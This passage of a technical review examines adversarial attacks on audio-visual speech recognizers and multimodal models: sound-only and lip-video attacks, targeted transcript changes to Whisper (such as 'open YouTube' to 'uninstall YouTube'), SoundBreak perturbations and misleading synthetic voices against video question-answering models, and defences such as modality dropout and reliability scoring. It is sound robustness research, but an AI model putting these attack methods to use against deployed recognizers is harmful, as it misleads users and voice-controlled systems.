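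Clean sound did not protect TalkNet from the attack on the video, so a second stream does not guarantee protection. Chen and colleagues suggest that video was easier to attack because a clip has far more pixels than audio samples, but their budgets also matter, since they allowed numerically much larger changes to the video. Video may not be the weaker stream in speech recognition, where Ma and colleagues' joint attacks lost more strength when they reduced the sound budget than when they reduced the video budget.

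Speech recognition and active speaker detection also use the streams differently. In speech recognition, the sound and the lips both carry the words, so either can in principle make up for the other. In active speaker detection, the answer is "speaking" only if there is a voice and it belongs to the visible face. Clean sound alone can show that someone is talking, but not that it is the person on screen. TalkNet's failure under the video attack may therefore be partly due to the task, and a speech recognizer would get more usable information from the same clean sound.

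## If only the sound is attacked, do the clean lips restore the words?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. A literature search found no experiment in which researchers attacked only the sound, left the lip video unchanged and reported the recognizer's accuracy or word error rate (WER). The evidence on recovery (the share of the damage that the clean stream undoes) therefore has to come from related experiments.

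The closest attacks are those of Ma and colleagues, but they changed both the sound and the lip video in every run, so we can infer little from their results about a sound-only attack. Their repeated attacks cut a word classifier's accuracy from 97.20% to almost zero. Changing the sound alone could have left accuracy anywhere between 0% and 97.20%.

A direct test would run the same clips with the attacked sound alone, with the attacked sound and clean lips, and with the clean lips alone. Researchers have published the first and third measurements separately, on different speech. Together they show roughly how many words need restoring and how many of those lip reading could supply.

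### How bad is the attacked sound on its own?

G and colleagues used the one-step gradient method to attack recognizers that use only sound. These included Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, and distil-Whisper large-v3, a compressed version of a large one. The tests used clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

| Recognizer | WER without attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.06 |
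|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 5.60% | 10.25% | 26.74% | 64.80% |
| distil-Whisper large-v3 | 2.10% | 3.83% | 6.37% | 37.72% |
| Wav2Vec | 3.28% | 15.37% | 31.38% | 45.37% |

The budgets for the Whisper models apply to frequency features and those for Wav2Vec apply to raw samples, so their values can't be compared directly.

The noise was also probably much louder than the paper suggests. For Wav2Vec at the largest budget, one table gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 decibels (dB) and another gives 6 dB. Only the lower figure is consistent with how much larger this budget is than the smallest one.

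Even so, these error rates are far from the worst case, because the one-step method is a weak attack. The stronger attacks described earlier made DeepSpeech output the attacker's chosen phrase every time and fooled Whisper models of every size on most inputs. Using repeated steps, G and colleagues made distil-Whisper transcribe "Okay Google, open YouTube" as "Okay Google, uninstall YouTube". A sound-only attack can therefore cause anything from a few wrong words to a completely false transcript.

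### How much could lip reading restore?

A recognizer that detected the attack and ignored the sound would have to rely on lip reading, and how well that works depends heavily on the speech. On LRS3, a collection of TED talks, USR 2.0 has a word error rate of 17.6% from the lips alone.

Buitrago, Gálvez and Hernando (2026) got much worse results in the Spanish tests they report in *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation*. They trained separate versions of a recognizer for sound, lips and both, partly on photographs of faces with computer-animated lips. On the LIP-RTVE collection, the WER was 68% from the lips alone and 8.1% from both streams. On the Spanish part of MuAViC, it was 98% from the lips and 15.7% from both.

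The table shows what recovery would be if the recognizer dropped the attacked sound entirely. Its three columns assume that the attack on the sound produces a WER of 40%, 65% or 100%. The first two values are close to the WERs of the two Whisper models under the one-step attack at the largest budget, and 100% represents a stronger attack.

| Test speech | Attacked sound alone: 40% WER | 65% WER | 100% WER |
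|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3 (English) | 57% | 74% | 83% |
| LIP-RTVE (Spanish) | −88% | −5% | 35% |
| MuAViC (Spanish) | −239% | −67% | 2% |

A negative value means that ignoring the sound would do more harm than the attack did. On LIP-RTVE, ignoring the sound helps only once the attack has raised the WER above 68%. On MuAViC, the lip reader gets almost nothing right, so even a perfect attack detector would hardly help.

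Recovery could exceed these figures after a weak attack, because the sound may still carry most of the words, and a recognizer that combined it well with the lips could do better than either stream alone. When the attack is strong, the sound mostly leads to wrong words, so matching the accuracy of lip reading alone is a more realistic goal.

Lip readers also do far worse on ordinary English conversation than on LRS3, so clean lip video would be more likely than usual to restore the words when a sound-only attack is tested on LRS3.

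### The viseme limit

Even perfect lip video can't restore every word, because some words look the same on the lips. Suppose a speaker says "bat" and an attack on the sound favours "cat". Clean lip video can rule out "cat", because the lips close at the start of "bat" but not "cat". It can't distinguish "bat" from "pat" or "mat", which all begin with the same viseme.

A small calculation shows both effects. Say the lips give "bat", "pat" and "mat" a probability of 33% each and "cat" 1%, while the attacked sound gives "cat" 90% and splits the rest equally. If all four words are equally common, multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them gives:

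| Word | From attacked sound | From clean lips | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 90% | 1% | 21% |
| "bat" | 3.3% | 33% | 26% |
| "pat" | 3.3% | 33% | 26% |
| "mat" | 3.3% | 33% | 26% |

The lip video rules out the attacker's word but leaves three equally likely candidates, only one of which is right. A recognizer that guessed among them would be wrong two times in three, so an attacker who wanted any error would still usually succeed.

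Context can settle the choice. After "he swung the", "bat" is far more likely than "mat", but in "put the bat by the door", "mat" fits just as well. Context doesn't help identify the letters in GRID commands.

The surrounding words also have to be right for context to help. *Read My Lips* gives a rough idea of how much they add. It silenced one to ten consecutive words in each clip and left the rest of the sound intact. Auto-AVSR, reading only the lips, got the whole missing passage exactly right 30.7% of the time. Giving a language model Auto-AVSR's candidate readings and a transcript of the remaining sound raised this to 36.2%. If an attacker perturbs the whole recording, the rest of the transcript may also be wrong, and the language model could then favour a word that fits those errors.

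Lip video could correct only some of the errors that G and colleagues caused in sound-only recognizers. Their untargeted attack made Whisper Tiny transcribe "the beak of it" as "the peak of it". B and P look the same on the lips, so clean video would not have helped. But the change from "open" to "uninstall" would have been visible, because the lips close for the P in "open" and never close in "uninstall". A targeted attack changed "call 911" to "call 999". This change would be visible too, because "one" starts with rounded lips and "nine" doesn't.

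Clean lips should therefore help more against most targeted attacks than against untargeted ones, because a targeted attacker usually has to replace words with others that look different on the lips, while an untargeted attacker can use any wrong word that looks similar. A targeted attacker who can choose among several useful targets might still find one that looks similar.

An experiment on sound-only attacks could use visemes, groups of speech sounds that look alike on the lips, to find out why recovery was incomplete. If the remaining errors were mostly confusions between words that look alike, such as "beak" and "peak", the recognizer would already be getting what it could from the lips. If it output "cat" for "bat", it would be failing to use the visible closing of the lips, and a better way of combining sound and video might fix the problem.

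### Bad sound can be worse than no sound

Tests with ordinary noise show that a fused model doesn't always use good lip evidence. Buitrago and colleagues found that their lip-only model did slightly better than the one with both streams once babble was more than 3 dB stronger than the speech. With noise from machines and the environment, this didn't happen until the noise was about 18 dB stronger.

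A second voice can do much more harm. *Read My Lips* tested recordings in which another person spoke 5 dB louder than the person on screen. USR 2.0 had a WER of 47.4% from the lips alone, but 104.3% when it also received the sound. Whisper, which had only the sound, reached 104.8%, so the clean lips restored almost none of the words. With both inputs, USR 2.0 may have transcribed the wrong person.

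An attack that makes the sound resemble another sentence could have a similar effect without a loud second voice, since the recognizer would again receive convincing evidence for words the speaker didn't say. In the targeted attacks by Ma and colleagues on GRID sentences, the sound perturbation's peak was on average 34 to 44 dB below the speech's peak when the transcript had to match the target exactly. Those attacks also changed the video, though, so changing the sound alone might take a stronger perturbation.

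### What SoundBreak found

Attacks on sound alone have had very different effects on other audio-visual tasks. Chen and colleagues' attack on active speaker detection (discussed in the previous section) did almost no harm. *SoundBreak* (January 2026) made a model that answers questions about videos fail on up to 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

The attack targeted three models that take video, sound and text: VideoLLaMA2, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. The main test was AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. The attack added the same ten-second perturbation to every clip, repeating it when a clip was longer. The search for this perturbation started from a recording of ringing bells.

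They tried six objectives, each aimed at a different part of the model, and then all six together. They also played the resulting perturbations over LibriSpeech recordings and gave these to Whisper large-v2, without adjusting them for it. The results for VideoLLaMA2 and Whisper were:

| Objective of the perturbation | Correct AVQA answers made wrong | Signal-to-noise ratio | Increase in Whisper's WER (points) |
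|---|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.27% | −11.48 dB | 97.2 |
| Change the sound encoder's output | 89.12% | −1.77 dB | 95.9 |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.72% | −1.02 dB | 10.0 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.21% | 0.33 dB | 4.7 |
| Randomize attention | 17.24% | 0.05 dB | 6.2 |
| Change the language model's internal states | 15.13% | 0.56 dB | 3.6 |
| All six | 96.03% | −6.23 dB | 49.1 |

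These perturbations were loud. A ratio of 0 dB means that the perturbation is as strong as the original sound, and at −6.23 dB it has about four times the power. The researchers allowed each sample to change by 0.3 to 1.0 on a scale where the loudest possible sound is 1, while Ma and colleagues allowed at most 0.03. *SoundBreak* describes some of its attacks as having low perceptual distortion. It bases this on a measure of image similarity applied to pictures of the sound's frequencies, but a listener would easily notice an added sound as strong as the original. The most successful perturbation that was weaker than the original sound made 56% of the correct answers wrong.

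The 96% figure also applies to only one model and one set of questions. On questions about musical performances, the same perturbation succeeded only 13.8% of the time. A perturbation computed on music clips succeeded 89% of the time on those questions but only 2.3% of the time on AVQA. So a perturbation that works on many clips may still depend on the kind of sound they contain.

The two Qwen models seemed much more robust. Perturbations computed for each of them with the first objective in the table succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time. This may be partly because the search for perturbations was poor. On VideoLLaMA2, the same objective's success rate rose from 10% to 93% when the researchers used more training clips and steps. The low rates for the Qwen models therefore don't show that clean video protected them.

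The Whisper results are relevant to AVSR because several audio-visual recognizers use Whisper to process sound. Two of the perturbations ruined its transcripts almost completely, even though the researchers had computed them for a different model. *SoundBreak* concludes that speech recognizers respond mainly to how much an attack distorts the sound. The table only partly supports this. The perturbation with all six objectives was stronger than the one aimed at the sound encoder but did about half as much damage to Whisper, so the kind of distortion must matter too. Whisper received no lip video, so these results again measure only the damage that the lips would have to repair.

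### Why question answering differs from transcription

We can't use a success rate in question answering to calculate how many words the lips would restore. An answer to an AVQA question is either right or wrong, while a transcript with two wrong words out of ten is still useful. Many AVQA questions also need both sound and images, so the clean video may not contain the answer. In speech recognition, the lips move with every word, although they show some sounds poorly. VideoLLaMA2 also uses a general-purpose image encoder, which is a poor substitute for a network trained to read lips.

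In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) found that it matters a great deal whether the answer is visible. They left the video unchanged and added a synthetic voice to the soundtrack that repeatedly named a wrong answer, a simpler method than computing a perturbation. Their test used misleading sound, but it still shows how models handle a false stream beside a clean one.

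One of their test sets, MMA-Bench, has separate questions about what is visible and what is audible:

| Model | Visual questions, clean sound | Visual questions, misleading voice | Audio questions, clean sound | Audio questions, misleading voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.25% | 96.49% | 94.96% | 84.27% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.88% | 86.93% | 57.39% | 47.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.68% | 63.83% | 46.60% | 34.46% |

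Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always relied on the clean video when the video contained the answer, but the voice misled it more often on questions about the sound. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, lost about as much accuracy on visual questions as on audio ones. On WorldSense, whose questions require reasoning about both sound and video, Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell from 69.27% to 37.22%, and it chose the answer the voice gave 43.41% of the time. In that test, the voice announced one of the multiple-choice options as the answer, which a model might take as a hint from the user.

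Transcription falls somewhere between the two kinds of question, because the sound is normally the best evidence of what someone said, but the lips show part of it too. Gemini's results suggest that a capable model can ignore false sound when clear visual evidence contradicts it. They don't show that it could do so from lip movements, which are much harder to interpret than a visible cat or horse.

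### An in-car camera against inaudible commands

Video can also help without restoring any words, by showing that a command is suspicious. Guan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tried this as a defence for voice-controlled cars in *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*. They assumed an attacker who drives close behind and sends commands by ultrasound. People can't hear the signal, but the circuits in many microphones turn it back into ordinary speech. The recognizer then transcribes the command correctly, although nobody in the car gave it.

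The camera in this study faced the road, not the driver. A neural network received a spoken command ("go", "left", "right" or "stop") and a picture of a road sign, and decided whether they matched. The study used 1,200 photographs of German road signs, 300 for each command. Matching pairs counted as normal and mismatched pairs as simulated attacks. The best networks correctly classified 99% of the normal pairs and 89.2% of the simulated attacks.

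Guan and colleagues did not play any ultrasound in this test, and their simulated attacker did not adapt to the defence. The network can only catch commands that conflict with a visible sign. An attacker following the car would see many of the same signs and could wait for a stop sign before sending "stop". An attacker who picked one of the four commands at random would still match the sign a quarter of the time. The defence could also reject genuine commands, because drivers often want to turn left where no sign tells them to.

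A camera aimed at the driver's mouth would give more direct evidence. If the car receives "stop" while the driver's mouth is closed, the driver can't have said it, and the system can detect this without telling P from B. But an attacker could wait until the driver was talking. An attack that perturbs the driver's own speech would get past this check entirely, because the mouth moves in time with the voice. The system would then have to read the words from the lips.

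## If only the lip video is attacked, does the clean sound restore the words?

No published experiment seems to have attacked only the lip video of an audio-visual recognizer and measured the effect on the transcripts. In theory, clean sound should restore nearly every word, because recognizers make few errors from sound alone. But tests with covered, missing and mismatched lips show that bad video can still cause errors.

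The joint attacks by Ma and colleagues at least show that perturbing the video had an effect. The table gives the share of attempts in which they made their GRID transcriber output a chosen command. A transcript counts as a close match if its word error rate (WER) against that command is below 50%.

| Sound budget | Exact match, pixel budget 4 | Exact match, pixel budget 8 | Close match, pixel budget 4 | Close match, pixel budget 8 |
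|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2% | 8% | 42% | 67% |
| 512 | 19% | 36% | 78% | 94% |
| 1,024 | 66% | 77% | 99% | 100% |

With the smallest sound budget, doubling the pixel budget quadrupled the exact matches and raised the share of close matches by 25 points. But even with the larger pixel budget, cutting the sound budget to a quarter lowered the exact matches from 77% to 8%. So an attack on the video alone would probably have forced very few whole commands. Causing any wrong word should be much easier, but Ma and colleagues did not try that on sentences.

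In other tasks, attacks on the video alone have had very different effects. Chen and colleagues' attack on active speaker detection did considerable damage even though the sound was clean. In *Multifaceted Evaluation of Audio-Visual Capability for MLLMs*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how well two multimodal language models recognized actions and sound events, rather than speech. Perturbing only the video lowered the models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

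### Why clean sound should be enough

On LRS3, the best recognizers get about one word in a hundred wrong from clean sound, so they could ignore the video and lose almost no accuracy. *Dr. SHAP-AV* used Shapley values to show that they already rely mainly on the sound.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* also tracks how this reliance changes over the course of a transcript, using the 20 longest test clips. In clean speech, Omni-AVSR's audio share rose from 63% at the start to 72% at the end, and Whisper-Flamingo's rose from 65% to 71%. The video therefore has the most influence at the start, where a mistake can also do the most harm because it can affect all the later words. AV-HuBERT's audio share varied by less than 3 points.

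In every recognizer examined, each stretch of video mainly influenced the words spoken at about the same time. An attacker who perturbed only a few frames would probably damage the nearby words and leave most of the sentence intact, unless an early error caused the decoder to make more errors later.

Speech recognition from clean sound is so accurate that the recovery figure can be high even when the video attack succeeds. A better test is to compare the recognizer's accuracy under attack with its accuracy on the sound alone.

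### The video matters more in noise

Clean sound makes the video almost unnecessary, but noise quickly changes that. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Visual Hallucination Elevates Speech Recognition*, list WERs on LRS3 for two recognizers, AV-HuBERT and AVEC, with babble at different levels:

| Babble | AV-HuBERT, sound alone | AV-HuBERT, both | AVEC, sound alone | AVEC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
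| None | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 10 dB weaker than speech | 2.6% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 5 dB weaker | 5.1% | 2.6% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| As strong as speech | 15.7% | 5.8% | 32.4% | 4.9% |
| 5 dB stronger | 62.3% | 16.6% | 75.9% | 11.2% |
| 10 dB stronger | 97.5% | 34.9% | 97.4% | 34.9% |

The gap between each recognizer's two columns is roughly what an attacker could gain by making the video useless, without adding false evidence. For AV-HuBERT, the gap is 0.6 points in clean sound and almost 46 points when the babble is 5 dB stronger than the speech. The attacker changes only the video in both cases, but noisy sound can't restore words that the babble has drowned out. Video that pointed to the wrong words could do more damage.

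The kind of noise matters too. With noise 10 dB stronger than the speech, the recognizers in *Dr. SHAP-AV* had word error rates of 26.3% to 40.9% in babble, but only 2.6% to 7.8% with music or environmental sounds, which also shifted them less towards the video. A video attack should therefore do more harm in a crowded room than next to loud music.

A recognizer can avoid video attacks by not using a camera. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict lip features from the sound, and gave the recognizer these predictions instead of real video. They first sorted sound features into 800 clusters and lip features into 1,000, so that each clip became two sequences of cluster numbers. The network learned to turn the sound sequence into the lip sequence, much as a translation program turns one language into another.

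With babble 5 dB stronger than the speech, this system had a WER of 14.3% on LRS3, compared with 10.3% with the real lip video. With clean sound, the WERs were 2.2% and 2.0%. However, the predicted lips can't contain information about the words that isn't already in the sound. The sound-only recognizers that did much worse than this system in the comparison also differed from it in design and training, so the predicted lips may not explain all of the improvement.

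### Covered lips and missing frames

Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *Restoring Speaking Lips from Occlusion for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, tested what happens when something hides the mouth. They pasted an object over the mouth in about 30% of the frames and ran the clips through four recognizers that had trained only on unobstructed video. On LRS2, the WER changed as follows:

| Recognizer | Noise 10 dB weaker than speech | 5 dB weaker | As strong as speech | 5 dB stronger |
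|---|---|---|---|---|
| TM-CTC | 13.8% → 16.4% | 18.8% → 25.5% | 29.5% → 42.7% | 46.8% → 66.7% |
| Conformer | 8.2% → 8.9% | 11.1% → 13.1% | 19.0% → 25.8% | 33.4% → 48.7% |
| P&U net | 5.7% → 6.7% | 7.4% → 9.2% | 11.4% → 16.3% | 21.2% → 32.6% |
| AV-HuBERT | 3.48% → 3.48% | 3.80% → 3.95% | 5.18% → 6.58% | 10.62% → 13.87% |

Covering the lips did more harm as the noise grew, which is consistent with the recognizers relying more on the video. AV-HuBERT lost nothing in the weakest noise and only 3 points in the strongest, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its training on a larger dataset. Covering more of the frames, up to 70%, raised P&U net's errors further. None of these tests used clean sound.

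The way a recognizer uses the lips may also matter. P&U net first decodes words from the lips, then uses them as a starting point for interpreting the sound. On LRS3, in the weakest noise, covering the lips raised P&U net's WER from 4.0% to 5.7%, while Conformer's rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. This may be because bad video causes errors in P&U net before it has made full use of the sound. But the two recognizers differ in other ways, and on LRS2 Conformer's WER rose more than P&U net's in all but the weakest noise.

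Wang and colleagues' software finds frames in which an object covers the mouth, masks the object and redraws the mouth using the noisy sound and a nearby frame in which the lips are visible. In the strongest noise on LRS2, this undid 62% to 75% of the increase in WER caused by the covered frames. The detector found 99.7% of those frames, but it was trained to detect objects in front of the mouth. An adversarial perturbation leaves the mouth in view, so the detector might miss the altered frames.

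In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when whole video frames are missing, a recognizer that combines sound and lip video can do worse than one that uses only sound. They replaced some video frames with blank padding in noisy Mandarin recordings where people often talked over each other. Training on such incomplete videos made the recognizer more robust to missing frames but less accurate when the video was complete.

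This seems to conflict with *Dr. SHAP-AV*, in which removing the video barely changed the WER. One reason may be that *Dr. SHAP-AV* used clean English talks for that test. It also set the lip features to zero after the video encoder had computed them, while Dai and colleagues changed the frames themselves. If an encoder has never seen blank frames in training, it may turn them into features that cause mistakes, even in a recognizer that can do without video features. An attacker also changes pixels, so the test by Dai and colleagues is the closer comparison.

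An attacker might only need to disrupt lip tracking, without fooling the lip encoder. Dai and colleagues list lip-tracking errors among the common causes of missing video, so a perturbation that made the tracking software lose the mouth could have much the same effect as removing the frames.

### Lips that form another syllable

Covering the lips mostly removes visual evidence. To test the effect of false visual evidence when the sound is clean, researchers have paired the sound of one syllable with lip video of another, using mismatches that produce the McGurk effect in people.

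Portillo López (2026), in *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise*, tested this on AV-HuBERT and 44 people. The clips combined audio of a person saying "ba" with video of a person saying "ga", timed so that the burst of the "b" coincided with the widest opening of the mouth. AV-HuBERT processed 25 of these clips, and each person saw one.

| Response to the sound "ba" with "ga" lips | AV-HuBERT | People |
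|---|---|---|
| "ba" (the sound) | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| "da" (a blend) | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| "ga" (the lips) | 0% | 13.6% |
| "pa" | 0% | 6.8% |

When the sound and lips both gave "ba", AV-HuBERT was right on 24 of 25 clips, so the false lips caused most of its errors even though the sound was clean. If we treat the "ga" lips as the attacked stream and assume that they would never be read as "ba" on their own, recovery is (100 − 68) / (100 − 4), or 33%. AV-HuBERT also gave the wrong answer "da" an average probability of 82%, so a system that flagged only uncertain transcripts would have missed many of these errors.

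This experiment used only 25 clips, so the true rate of "da" responses could plausibly lie between about 48% and 83%. Portillo López concludes that AV-HuBERT blends the streams significantly more often than people do, but a standard test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Isolated syllables are also unusually hard because the recognizer has no surrounding words to use as context. In a sentence, the decoder might reject a "da" that made no sense.

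Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, used nine combinations of whole words. In one, the sound was "bat", the lips formed "vet" and the expected blend was "vat". In another, "might" and "die" were expected to blend into "night". They tested several versions of AV-HuBERT, an older recognizer called Deep AVSR and a small network of their own. For each mismatched clip, they compared the network's internal features with its features for ordinary recordings of the three words and chose the closest match, rather than asking for a transcript.

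When tested with clean sound, networks trained on noisy speech output the word on the lips, or a blend of it and the word in the sound, more often than similar networks trained on clean speech. In Grasse and Tata's own network, this tendency grew as they raised the babble in training from 10 dB below the speech to 5 dB above it. When the training babble was 10 or 15 dB above the speech, the network always output the word in the sound, and they could not explain why.

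Engineers often train recognizers on noisy speech so that the recognizers learn to use lip video. The same training may make false lip video more harmful, even when the sound alone is good enough to recognize the words. The evidence is indirect because the study looked at internal features, and a decoder might still have written the right word.

Neither study added noise to the sound during the test. Earlier research on people, which Grasse and Tata cite, found that noise makes the McGurk effect more likely. Recognizers probably behave the same way, since most of them rely more on the lips when the sound is noisy.

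The comparisons with people are hard to interpret. The 14 people Grasse and Tata tested chose the blended word more often than the networks did. But they also chose it 74.4% of the time when they heard the sound with a blank screen, so the lips can't explain most of those answers. In *Multimodal Integration in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Schweitzer, Montagnini and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that AV-HuBERT is still mediocre at combining sound and lips compared with people.

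### How much speech can a chosen video change for people?

People also sometimes mishear clean sound when the lip video doesn't match it. Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, estimated how much ordinary English a deliberately chosen video could make people mishear. They dubbed the unchanged sound over video of the same speaker mouthing something slightly different.

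They first tested pairs of speech sounds on ten people and found ten consonants that false lip movements could make people mishear. They then sampled 200 words from novels, in proportion to their frequency, and found that 147 contained at least one of these consonants. Twenty new listeners misheard 10.0% of those 147 words from sound alone and 24.8% with the misleading video. For 17% of the 200 sampled words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30% (apparently percentage points).

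Guan and Valiant chose about 30 sentences from *Little Women* that they expected to be vulnerable to misleading video and tested them on 1,306 people online. The error rate was 13.4% with the original video and 32.8% with the misleading one. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates." The misleading video raised errors by more than 10% for 23 sentences. The paper gives the size of its original sample of ordinary short sentences as both 200 and 300, so these 23 make up either 11.5% or 7.7% of it.

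These figures probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do, since Guan and Valiant used one speaker and a short list of substitutions. They also found that sentences were harder to alter than single words, and suggested that context helps people fill in what they misheard. A recognizer with a good language model might benefit in the same way.

### How dubbed lips differ from a computed perturbation

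Guan and Valiant point out that a dubbed clip is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the voice and the lips form different words. A recognizer that changes its answer because of the dubbed lips is responding to real but misleading evidence. In a perturbed video, by contrast, the lips still form the right word and a person would notice nothing wrong.

Dubbing also has no limit on how much a pixel can change, and replacing closed lips with an open mouth can change one by far more than the 4 or 8 levels that Ma and colleagues allowed on GRID. An attacker who must keep the changes that small may not be able to imitate another syllable well enough to override clean sound. But if a perturbation did make the video encoder produce the same features as real "ga" lips, the rest of the recognizer would respond exactly as it does to the real ones. FATALRead's success against lip-reading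 models makes something like this plausible.

A perturbation could also do more harm than dubbing. The dubbed lips weren't chosen to mislead AV-HuBERT as much as possible, while an attacker can use the whole recognizer to search for the wrong word that is easiest to produce. This would often be a word that sounds like the original but looks different on the lips. For example, "might" and "night" sound similar, but only M closes the lips. When someone says "might", the sound favors it over "night" by a relatively small margin, and the lips normally add to that margin. If an attacker made the lip video favor "night" instead, that might be enough to change the word.

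An attack on the lip video would work best on words that sound alike, whereas an attack on the sound works best on words that look alike on the lips, such as "bat" and "pat". A video attack would have much more trouble turning "set" into "place", because they sound clearly different in clean audio. Noise in the audio would make more words vulnerable by making them harder to tell apart by sound.

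## Which training and fusion methods make a recognizer fall back on the clean stream?

Several methods help speech recognizers cope with noise, covered lips or missing video, but researchers don't seem to have tested any of them against adversarial attacks. They have tested two other defences against such attacks, but on tasks other than transcription.

| Method | Task in the tests | Damage in the tests |
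|---|---|---|
| Modality dropout | Transcription | Missing video, background noise |
| Reliability scoring | Transcription | Covered or blurred lips, babble |
| Training on joint corruption | Transcription | Covered lips, pixelated faces, background noise |
| Odd-one-out defence | Recognizing actions, objects and sentiment | White-box attack on one input by an attacker who knows the defence |
| Audio-visual adversarial training | Recognizing events | White-box attack on sound and video together |

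### Hiding one stream during training

Modality dropout hides one stream in some of the training clips, usually by replacing it with zeros. The recognizer has to transcribe those clips from the other stream, so it learns to manage without the hidden one. Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, write the version that hides the video as

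v′_i = z · v_i for every frame i

Here v_i is the video at frame i, and z is either 1 or 0, drawn at random once per clip. Drawing z separately for every frame works less well, because training then almost never includes a clip with no video at all. Even if each of 512 frames had a 90% chance of being dropped, all of them would be dropped in fewer than one clip in 10²³.

The choice of which stream to hide during training makes a large difference. Rouditchenko and colleagues trained a multilingual version of Whisper-Flamingo and tested it on four languages, in babble noise as loud as the speech. When every training clip had both streams, the average word error rate (WER) was 44.6%, about the same as sound-only Whisper's 44.4%, so the lip video hadn't helped. Hiding the sound in half of the clips lowered the WER to 36.6%, while hiding the video in half of them left it at 44.6%. The model seems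 to learn to read lips well only if some training clips have no sound.

Hiding video frames during training can weaken lip reading. Dai and colleagues measured character error rates, the character-level version of WER, on noisy Mandarin recordings. A recognizer trained only on complete video had an error rate of 21.1% when tested with complete video and 26.7% with none. When every training clip had missing frames, the rates were 23.3% and 25.9%. The more video the researchers hid, the more the transcripts resembled those of a sound-only recognizer. Removing frames from only half of the clips avoided most of the lost accuracy on complete video, with rates of 21.7% and 25.6%. Starting from the recognizer trained on complete video, and also training the new model to match that recognizer's internal features, lowered the rates slightly further, to 21.1% and 25.5%.

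Chang and colleagues propose a strict standard: extra video, whether in training or in use, should never make a recognizer less accurate. They trained on 100,000 hours of YouTube video and tested in babble as strong as the speech:

| Training method | All video present | Every second frame missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 33.5% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Both streams, no dropout | 25.0% | 25.9% | 35.5% |
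| Both streams, whole videos hidden at random | 24.3% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Cascade | 26.1% | 28.7% | 31.1% |

Without dropout, the recognizer did worse with no video than one trained only on sound. Dropout solved this problem for this design but not for an older recurrent one, which still had a word error rate of 48.1% without video, compared with 46.4% for its sound-only version.

The cascade in the last row runs a sound-only network first, with an audio-visual network on top. When a frame has no video, the model skips the second network. This was the only method that met the standard in every design and at every noise level Chang and colleagues tried, but it was less accurate than dropout when all the video was present.

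A cascade would work well against an attack on the video if it were signaled to skip the attacked frames. In this system, separate face-tracking software reports which frames are missing. An attacked video still shows a face in every frame, so the tracker normally wouldn't report any as missing.

Modality dropout removes a stream during training, which is much milder than falsifying it, so a recognizer can learn to work from clean lip video without learning when to ignore falsified audio. Tests with mismatched syllables and words suggest that relying more on the lips might also make attacks on the video more harmful.

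### Scoring how reliable each stream is

In *Watch or Listen* (2023), Hong, Kim and colleagues tried to train a recognizer to detect when a stream is unreliable. They first showed that damaged video could cause errors even when the sound was clean. On LRS2, covering the lips and adding blur or visual noise raised the WER of Conformer, a fused recognizer, from 4.6% to 9.7%. A sound-only recognizer had a WER of 4.6%, so ignoring the video would have avoided the increase.

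Their method, AV-RelScore, adds a small network to each stream. It examines how the stream's features change over time and gives each feature a score s between 0 (unreliable) and 1 (reliable). It then changes the feature f to

f′ = f + f · s

The scores double the size of a reliable feature and leave an unreliable one unchanged, so they can at most double one stream's influence relative to the other's. In the earlier additive example, the attacked sound favoured the wrong word by 6 points and the clean lips favoured the right one by 1.5. Doubling the lips' contribution would still leave the wrong word ahead by 3. The scores alone can't switch a stream off, though later layers in AV-RelScore can reduce its influence further.

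Each scoring network also takes only its own stream as input. It can learn to recognize a cup in front of the mouth or a burst of babble from the features, but it doesn't compare the sound with the lip movements. A small perturbation may not resemble any of the corruption used in training, and a white-box attacker could choose one that also raises the attacked stream's score.

Hong and colleagues trained all the recognizers in their main comparison on damaged clips. The table gives results on LRS2 with covered, blurred or noisy lips:

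| Recognizer | Clean sound | Babble 5 dB stronger than speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 4.17% | 17.58% |
| Conformer | 5.03% | 20.15% |
| V-CAFE | 4.69% | 14.07% |
| AV-RelScore | 4.25% | 13.36% |

Including damaged video in training by itself cut Conformer's WER with clean sound from 9.7% to about 5%. AV-RelScore did slightly worse than the sound-only recognizer. The gap was larger on LRS3, where AV-RelScore's WER was 2.95% and the sound-only recognizer's was 2.53%. A fused model should do at least as well as its clean stream alone, and AV-RelScore narrowly missed that standard even with ordinary damage.

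The reliability scores contributed little. In the strongest babble, Conformer had a WER of 20.15%. Letting each stream attend to the other lowered it to 13.70%, and adding the reliability scores lowered it only to 13.36%, so about 95% of the improvement came from the attention layers.

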